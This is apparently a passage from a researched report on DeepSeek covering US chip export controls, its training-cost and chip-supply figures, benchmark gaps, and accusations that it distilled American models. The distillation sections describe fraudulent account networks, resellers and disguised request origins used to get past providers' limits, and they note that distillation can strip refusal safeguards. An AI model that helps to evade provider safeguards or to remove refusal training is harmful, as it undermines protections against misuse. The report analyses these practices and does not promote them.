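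### Liang's own account of the shortage

Supporters of the controls often quote Liang, as Anthropic did. Asked in a 2024 interview about plans to raise money, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in ChinaTalk's translation. He said this six months before R1, and it is good evidence that the controls held DeepSeek back. He also said that more investment does not mean more innovation, or big companies would have monopolised all innovation. That remark fits the Brookings view better, although he was talking about money.

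CSIS, like Anthropic, blames the chip restrictions for the up to fourfold computing gap that Liang described. But in the translated interview, Liang attributes the gap to data efficiency and to model structure and training, all of which are matters of method.

According to the 2026 minutes, Liang went further and attributed all the differences between the two countries in talent, models and applications to computing power. Zhang notes that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes were genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company suspended a funding round days after the comments spread, which suggests it took the leak seriously. Liang was also asking investors for money at the time, so he had a reason to stress the lack of resources.

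If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek considered itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. Critics of the export controls can point to how much DeepSeek achieved with so little computing power, while supporters can point to the delay. The minutes also suggest that the controls were only part of DeepSeek's problem and that money had become another. Even if the company spent all its new funding on computing, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest ones.

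### Keeping the controls and changing them

Neither RAND nor CSIS thinks DeepSeek's success is a reason to lift the controls, but both accept that the early rules were flawed. RAND, like Anthropic, wanted Washington to restrict the H20 and give the Commerce Department's export bureau more money. It also wanted the bureau to hire staff who understand chips, and wanted the rules to change faster when the technology does.

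According to CSIS, the controls' success depends on stopping large-scale smuggling and on keeping Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. Allen expected both to be extremely difficult and thought that controls could at best slow China down. He considered a lead of more than a year or two unrealistic even with very aggressive controls (Fortune, 2025). RAND and CSIS support much the same measures as Anthropic but expect less from them, and neither suggests that a temporary lead might become permanent.

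Better rules also make enforcement harder. While the A800 and H800 were legal, they were good enough that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. After Washington barred them, smuggling grew. CSIS cites journalists who interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which had completed deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines to fool inspectors. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes Liang as saying in the leaked minutes that DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than its competitors do because it can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

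Brookings had already listed the black market and computing rented abroad as weaknesses of the controls. It preferred to stay ahead of China through domestic investment and light regulation. The United States can do both and still restrict chip exports, so they are an alternative to the controls only if the controls do more harm than good.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this case depends on what DeepSeek spent and which chips it had. Brookings made its argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and mentioned unconfirmed suggestions that the company had more computing power than it disclosed. If it did, a chip shortage explains less of its success. Critics of the controls could instead argue that restricted chips get through, but the more of them DeepSeek obtained, the weaker the claim that a shortage made it inventive.

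Which chips DeepSeek used also matters to supporters of the controls. If it trained its models only on H800s, the fault lay in a rule that Washington has since corrected. Any use of smuggled H100s would mean that enforcement also failed, which is harder to fix. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s.

The two sides also disagree about whether more chips would have put DeepSeek ahead. CSIS thinks it entirely possible that China would already lead in AI without the controls, because its companies had been spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones. Allen said in later CSIS testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that China might even have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. Brookings suggests that DeepSeek would have used its chips less carefully if it had had plenty of them. Liang's statements favour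 CSIS, since he was in a good position to know and wanted more chips, but they do not show how much better his models would have been.

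## What DeepSeek's models cost and which chips trained them

DeepSeek has published enough about two training runs for outsiders to check the stated costs, but almost nothing about its total spending or its full stock of chips. Information about those comes from estimates, unnamed officials and press reports.

### The $5.6 million figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a number of chip hours and multiplies it by an assumed price. Training on a trillion tokens took about 180,000 H800 hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster of 2,048 chips. The data came to 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 2.664 million hours. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours on training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, so the total is

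$$2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the figure is what the run would have cost at rental prices rather than what the company paid. It leaves out salaries, and DeepSeek itself excluded earlier experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The 5,000 hours also seem too few to include training the early R1-series model used to train V3 to reason. US agencies have since alleged that the figure also omits the value of data distilled from American models.

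The number of chip hours is believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so its main training stage needed about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. If they took 2.664 million hours, each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second. That is roughly a third of an H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, and a sixth of its peak in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Neither share is unusual. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas and predicted 2.5 million hours, though only $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computing. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* arrives at $5.3 million for the main stage, but from DeepSeek's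 own inputs, so it confirms only the multiplication.

V3's weights are public, so anyone can count its parameters, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much text, the training run would have cost about $11 million, which is still not much for a model of this quality.

V3's design also explains why it needed so much less computing than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares it with. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion. On similar amounts of text, Llama therefore needs about 11 times as much computing. Meta used about 11 times as many chip hours, so the design accounts for the gap without a hidden second DeepSeek cluster.

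### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1's further training in September 2025, when *Nature* published a version of its paper that also denied deliberate distillation. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours. Making the fine-tuning examples took another 5,000 chip hours. The total was 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour.

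This is about 5% of V3's chip time, which supports Amodei's guess that making R1 from V3 was very cheap. That cost covers only the last step. R1 cost about $5.9 million including the base model. Neither figure includes the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

The disclosure also weakened an early suspicion that DeepSeek had deliberately left out R1's computing figure because it would have revealed more chips than the company's story implied. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) raised this suspicion in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis on 31 January 2025, after noting that the original R1 paper gave no such figure. The 512 chips DeepSeek later disclosed are a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. They may still have been right that the whole effort took much more computing, since the $294,000 does not count failed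 attempts.

### The estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips

Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They pointed to orders for many more H20s to account for the rest. The chips were in more than one location, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer and used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

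A week earlier Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. SemiAnalysis rejected that claim. An H800 is about as fast as an H100, but by RAND's ratio it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100. If the remaining 30,000 chips were all H20s, DeepSeek's stock had the raw performance of about 24,500 H100s, about half of what Wang claimed. Wang's claim also implies smuggling on a huge scale, because Nvidia could never lawfully sell the H100 in China. By SemiAnalysis's account, four fifths of the chips were types that Chinese companies could buy legally at the time.

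SemiAnalysis's estimate is an informed guess. The firm follows chip supply closely, but it named no supplier, invoice or witness, and it shared its detailed model only with paying clients. Amodei's essay had given the same total two days earlier as an unconfirmed report, which may well have come from the same people. DeepSeek has not published its own count.

### How both figures can be right

Patel and colleagues estimate DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The server spending alone is almost 290 times the stated cost of V3. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not show that DeepSeek lied about V3, though many readers concluded that it had.

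The V3 run occupied 2,048 chips for about 57 days. SemiAnalysis counted roughly 24 times as many chips, and a company that buys a chip pays for its whole working life. A four-year life would be about 26 times as long as the run. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of more than 600 between the cost of the chips and the cost of the run. The actual ratio is lower, partly because H20s are cheaper. The $5.6 million leaves out the rest of the chips' time, which goes to experiments, failed runs, customers and trading.

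Salaries widen the gap further. SemiAnalysis counted about 150 employees and mentioned alleged offers of over $1.3 million to promising candidates. A year's pay for five people at that level would exceed the cost of the V3 training run.

American companies also spend far more than the cost of training a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic still had to raise billions. The fair comparisons are between V3's $5.6 million and Sonnet's training cost, or between DeepSeek's $1.6 billion in servers and an American lab's spending on servers. Much of the panic of January 2025 came from comparing the cost of DeepSeek's training run with American companies' budgets.

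DeepSeek was short of chips compared with its American rivals but had far more than V3 needed, so its engineers could try many ideas. Brookings' description of a lab that became inventive because it had so little fits the $5.6 million figure better than it fits the company's overall resources.

### Whether DeepSeek used barred chips

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia called DeepSeek's work an excellent advance and said it relied on computing that fully complied with the export controls. The chip hours support this claim for V3. DeepSeek could have bought its 2,048 H800s lawfully, and a lab with that many did not need smuggled chips to train V3 or R1. But Nvidia sells the chips and wants looser rules, and it may not know where its chips end up after a distributor sells them.

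The early official claims added little. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers it suspected contained Nvidia chips. The press linked the case to DeepSeek, but the charges did not name the company as the buyer. In April the US House select committee on China wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export. By then the restrictions covered the H800 and the H20, so the statement would be true even if DeepSeek had bought all the chips legally.

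In June 2025, a senior State Department official, whom Reuters did not name, said that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. The official offered no documents and would not say whether the attempts had succeeded. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Other people told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s acquired after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000. That is consistent with the SemiAnalysis estimate of about 10,000, although the sources may overlap.

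DeepSeek could lawfully have rented some H100s in other countries, so even access to 10,000 of them would not prove a breach of export controls. If the chips were in China, someone broke the controls to get them there.

Later claims concern Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. Washington has not allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwells in China. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. In this account, smugglers installed the servers in data centres in countries where they were legal and, after inspectors had checked them, took them apart and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia called the story far-fetched and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained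 its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how Washington knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

These two reports agree on the main point, and they are consistent with the leaked minutes of July 2026, in which Liang speaks of acquiring "noncompliant chips". The American prosecutions over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers also show that the method is realistic. It is therefore more likely than not that DeepSeek has used some barred chips since 2025. But neither Washington nor the press has published a shipping record, a serial number or a photograph of the machines, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. The officials also work for a government that is in a dispute with China over this issue. This evidence does not change the account of V3 and R1, which came out before Blackwells were widely available.

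If the Blackwell reports are true, they weaken both the critics' argument from scarcity and the claim that enforcement works. A few thousand chips is also far fewer than the millions Amodei was worried about.

### How the rules changed after January 2025

The Trump administration did not follow either the policy Anthropic had asked for or the one Nvidia wanted for long enough to test it. In April 2025 it started requiring a licence for H20 exports, which stopped the sales. In May it dropped the AI diffusion framework, just before companies would have had to comply. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

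Trump made a much larger concession in December 2025 by allowing H200 sales to China. The H200 has about the same computing performance as the H100, with more and faster memory. By RAND's ratio, 100,000 H200s can therefore do about as much training as 670,000 H20s. The formal rule of January 2026 required a review of each application and capped shipments to China at half the number Nvidia sold to American customers. Beijing at first held up imports, then gave several companies conditional permission to buy. Reuters reported that DeepSeek was one of them.

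For most of the period since R1, Chinese labs could get some good American chips, legally or otherwise, but not as many as they wanted. Some of the uncertainty about supply came from Beijing. The labs' progress in these two years therefore cannot show what would have happened under strict controls or free trade.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The most careful public measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. In April 2026, it tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with models that were only about two months old.

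The difference comes from the choice of tests, as CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

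V4 did well on public tests that developers have known for years. It did much worse on PortBench, which CAISI built and has kept private, so no developer can have trained on its questions. V4's score on the hacking challenges is an estimate based on part of the test.

CAISI combined such results into a single scale, on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 solves half the time.

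CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, and the Trump administration instructed it to evaluate Chinese models. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Epoch AI's separate index of test scores showed a similar lag in early 2026, with Chinese models about seven months behind on average since 2023.

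Other measures show a much smaller gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that the performance gap fell to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages do not contradict a lag of eight months, because when the best models approach full marks on a test, the difference in scores shrinks even if the weaker model takes just as long to catch up. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a gap of up to nine months and listed export controls among the causes.

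Other Chinese companies now matter here too. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at that time. In June 2026, a model from Zhipu, another Chinese lab, topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents.

All these comparisons cover only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, describes three models that Anthropic built between August and November 2026 and had not released by early December. The newest was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but the gap between the companies' best models, released or not, could be wider than the public tests suggest.

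### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's Ascend chips. By December 2026, DeepSeek was running a commercial model on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the company released the software it uses to serve its newer V4.1 Flash model on Ascend. This code could make it easier for other Chinese companies, which have mostly relied on software for Nvidia's chips, to switch to Ascend. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports DeepSeek's claim that its own operations had proved Ascend could serve models to the highest standard.

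Running a finished model is easier than training one. The best public sign of progress in training came in June 2026, when the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to further train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes this as post-training, the stage after the base model is complete. That stage can take only a small share of the computing, as R1's figures show.

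DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the story to a Chinese financial newspaper, which cited unnamed industry sources. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two unnamed people who say DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips.

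This is roughly what Jensen Huang predicted. Amodei's claim that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon has held up for training base models but looks weaker for running them. V5 will be the first real test, if DeepSeek trains it as planned.

### Amodei's forecast in December 2026

Amodei told Schneider that whether DeepSeek stayed near the frontier would depend on its chips. By CAISI's measure, it has since fallen further behind. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, while V4 came out about eight months after GPT-5. SemiAnalysis had expected the lag to grow once American labs spent more on reasoning models. However, the evidence that it has grown is suggestive at best, because the claim that R1 matched o1 relied on tests DeepSeek chose, and the company's own tests put V4 only two months behind. Even a lag of eight months is much shorter than the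 two-year lead Amodei wanted.

The prediction that has aged worst is Amodei's view that the very powerful AI he expected in 2026 or 2027 would take millions of chips to make. That period is not over, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, many of them far fewer. These included some that advanced the frontier, 机器之心 reports.

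A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 81 million H800 hours at the rate of V3's main training stage, and would cost about $160 million at $2 an hour. V3's cluster would need four and a half years to finish it. The 20,000 H100s and H800s in the SemiAnalysis estimate could do it in under six months, if DeepSeek used them for nothing else and they worked together as efficiently as the smaller cluster. A Chinese company could therefore carry out a run of that size with chips it probably already had in January 2025, but it could not at the same time run all the experiments a lab uses to decide which run is worth doing.

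Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, drew a similar distinction the same week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, but that computing remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The first half of this argument supports critics of the controls. If better methods account for most of the progress, a lab with good researchers can achieve a lot with limited hardware, as DeepSeek did. It is also strong evidence because Anthropic has campaigned for the controls. The second half supports the controls, since a lab that can run more experiments should find better methods sooner. That claim is harder to verify and suits Anthropic's position, and Barnett's finding that many training methods need few chips to develop gives some reason to doubt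 it.

Kaplan's account leaves a narrower case for the controls than the one Amodei made in January 2025. Keeping a country below some very large number of chips would not by itself stop it from training a frontier model, but it could slow the research that makes the next one better. How much that delay matters depends on whether American labs' methods stay secret. These labs publish much less than DeepSeek does, which forces Chinese researchers to rediscover the methods or learn what they can from the American models' outputs.

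## The accusation that DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs

OpenAI lets customers train on its models' outputs to improve their own applications, but its terms of use forbid using those outputs to build a competing model. Nine days after R1 came out, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had broken this rule. Anthropic and three US security agencies later made similar accusations, in more detail and with more confidence.

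To prove the accusation in full, an accuser would have to show that people working for DeepSeek collected the outputs, that DeepSeek trained a particular model on them, and that this improved the model. American companies can detect the collection from their records of who sends requests to their models and what those users ask for. The training takes place on DeepSeek's own machines, where the companies cannot observe it, so most of what they have published is about the collection.

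### The statements of January 2025

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor, made the earliest observation. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported on 29 January that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. The researchers believed these people might have links to DeepSeek, and Microsoft told OpenAI about the activity. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the activity could have broken OpenAI's terms of service, or that the group might have got around OpenAI's limits on how much data it could take.

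The timing fits the accusation, since data collected in autumn 2024 could have gone into V3 in December or R1 in January. But Microsoft's researchers were not certain who had collected it, and heavy use of an API is not in itself distillation. The article does not give the amount of data or name the OpenAI models it came from. Microsoft declined to comment, so outsiders had no evidence to check.

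David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had gone further on Fox News the day before. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled knowledge out of OpenAI models", and that intellectual property theft was possible. He expected the leading American companies to take steps against distillation over the next few months, and thought this would slow down "copycat models". Sacks may have seen non-public material, but as Bloomberg noted, he did not say what the evidence was.

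OpenAI was more careful than Sacks, who had in effect announced a day earlier that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and promised to share information as it learned more, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*. OpenAI had not yet reached a conclusion, and it neither confirmed nor corrected Sacks's claim.

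### OpenAI's letter to Congress

OpenAI gave a fuller public account a year later. On 12 February 2026, it sent the House Select Committee on China a letter titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". The committee had already judged it "highly likely" in April 2025 that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says OpenAI also released the letter publicly.

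In the letter, OpenAI moved from reviewing indications to accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American labs. According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by the Taipei Times (2026), an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically. It reported new methods of getting past its defences and pointed to unauthorised resellers of its services.

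Mahmood (2026), an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, quotes the letter's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" in testimony to the same committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. By this account, Chinese developers collected answers from OpenAI's models and also used the models to filter training data and to replace human feedback. For example, a developer might have a strong model discard the worst half of a set of examples, or pick which of two answers a user would prefer. The developer's own model then learns from the strong model's judgements as well as its answers. OpenAI said it had seen similar behaviour from several large Chinese developers and some university labs.

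Accounts tied to DeepSeek employees are better evidence than Microsoft's suspicion that some people might have links to the company. The hidden origin of the requests also matters, because any company that uses an API writes code to collect outputs, but an ordinary customer has little reason to disguise where its requests come from. Still, only OpenAI can examine the account records, though the letter is public. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the letter and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about it.

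The letter also says more about DeepSeek's later conduct than about V3 and R1. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was warning about the training of R1's successors, and FDD says the alleged copying continued throughout the year after R1. Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, nevertheless treated the original accusation as settled, saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". If DeepSeek employees were disguising their use of OpenAI's models in 2025, that would make it more likely, but would not prove, that they had also used them in 2024.

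### Anthropic's count of exchanges with Claude

Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic published the report that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google also described distillation attacks on its models that month. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, considered Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Anthropic gave these figures:

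| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounts for less than 1% of the total. MiniMax's campaign was almost 90 times as large.

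Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the traffic came through resellers and networks of false accounts. A single request usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give its full reasoning, which many ordinary customers might write. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

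Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence" by comparing IP addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, which suggested that someone was spreading one job across many accounts. Anthropic said it used the data attached to the requests to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek.

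Anthropic's claim is specific, and it would be risky to make falsely about identifiable people. But Anthropic did not name the researchers or publish any of the data. OpenAI's letter offers some support, because OpenAI has its own records and also traced accounts to DeepSeek employees. The two findings may not be fully independent, since Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs.

### What DeepSeek's prompts asked for

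Some of the prompts described in Anthropic's report gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. For the earlier question about the train's speed, the prompt would supply the question and the answer, and Claude would write the steps in between. Thousands of such replies make a set of worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. The method works without the strong model's real chain of thought, because the weaker model can also learn how to get from question to answer from a plausible reconstruction.

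Claude was also prompted to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The grades are useful for reinforcement learning on tasks other than mathematics and coding. No simple program can tell whether a legal summary is accurate and clear, but a strong model with a rubric can score it, and the score serves as the reward. If one exchange grades one answer and each question gets 16 answers, as in R1's training, 150,000 exchanges would cover about 9,400 questions.

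A third set of prompts asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

A developer building a model would want these tasks done, and it is hard to think of another use for so many of them. DeepSeek started R1's fine-tuning with only a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could noticeably improve a model. Anthropic did not say how many of the exchanges went to each task.

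Anthropic also gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and did not name a model that DeepSeek had trained with the data, so its figures cannot show whether Claude's outputs went into V3 or R1. Its case against MiniMax is stronger on this point. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

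The original effort may have been much smaller than these campaigns. Mahmood is certain that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models to make R1, but thinks its researchers probably used only a few accounts to produce a few thousand samples.

### The US agencies' advisory

The US government took up the accusation in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

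On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

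Unlike Anthropic, the agencies tied the copying directly to V3 and R1. They wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models and save on computing and research. They listed twelve American models that it had allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, although several of the twelve came out after R1. They also listed skills they said DeepSeek had copied, such as legal work, creative and professional writing, question answering and acting as an agent. Mathematics, the field in which R1 was most impressive, is on their list for Moonshot but not on the one for DeepSeek, though they did say in general terms that DeepSeek had targeted reasoning.

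The advisory's broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because the amount of data a company collects does not show how much its models depend on it. V3's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. But fine-tuning needs far less text than building a base model, and a small set of good examples can greatly change a model's behaviour. Measuring the copied data's contribution would require training the same model with and without it.

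The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading", because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models. They did not say what that cost was, and the price of the outputs would hardly change the figure. At $15 per million tokens, for example, a billion tokens would cost $15,000. The objection makes more sense if the true cost means what American companies spent building the models that produced the data, or what DeepSeek would have spent making equally good data itself. Either could be far more than $5.6 million. But DeepSeek had never presented the figure as its full cost, so the complaint is fairer as a warning to readers than as a charge of deception.

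Finally, the agencies wrote that the companies had "likely" acted with the Chinese government's awareness. Awareness is much less than direction or support, and the advisory's passages on attribution and DeepSeek contain no evidence even of that. Their only footnote cites DeepSeek's own technical report for the cost figure. The agencies may well have intelligence they can't publish, but readers have to trust their judgement. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

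More accusations followed that autumn, not all of them about DeepSeek. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). A month later, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* (IBTimes UK, 2026) relayed reports that both companies had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor the advisory measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall.

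### Lost investment

American labs spend billions of dollars developing models and recover the money through subscriptions and API fees, while DeepSeek gives its models away. The accusers' commercial argument is that if DeepSeek can get part of what that spending produced for the price of some API requests, the American companies earn less from their research and have less reason to fund more of it. Moolenaar described the Chinese approach as "steal, copy, and kill".

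The strength of this argument depends on how much DeepSeek's models benefited from copying. A good free model takes customers from OpenAI however DeepSeek trained it, and OpenAI has no claim against a competitor just for being cheaper.

"Steal" is also a stronger word than the known facts support. Toner explains that distillation can't give anyone the model itself, because the distiller gets only the model's answers and still has to build a model to train on them. The American companies treat the practice as a breach of contract, because it violates their terms of service. Toner thinks distillation might amount to taking trade secrets if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

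### Missing safeguards

American labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and monitor their hosted services for misuse. A developer who distils such a model chooses which questions to ask it. If the developer collects 100,000 answers about chemistry and coding and no refusals, the new model learns those subjects but gets no examples of when to refuse. The original lab's monitoring does not carry over either. OpenAI told Congress that safeguards are often lost when developers copy capabilities this way. Kratsios also said in the White House memo that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

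Anthropic argued that open weights make this worse, because no government can then control how the copied abilities spread. It also warned that foreign labs could pass these abilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies.

Distillation could plausibly copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, and Anthropic had found early in 2025 that R1 answered most of the company's questions about making biological weapons. However, developers can also leave out safeguards when they train entirely on their own data, and they can add safeguards after distilling. DeepSeek's last round of reinforcement learning for R1 rewarded harmless answers, though evidently not enough to make the model refuse those questions. The added danger of distillation is that it may bring a weakly protected model to a dangerous level of capability sooner.

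### A false picture of Chinese progress

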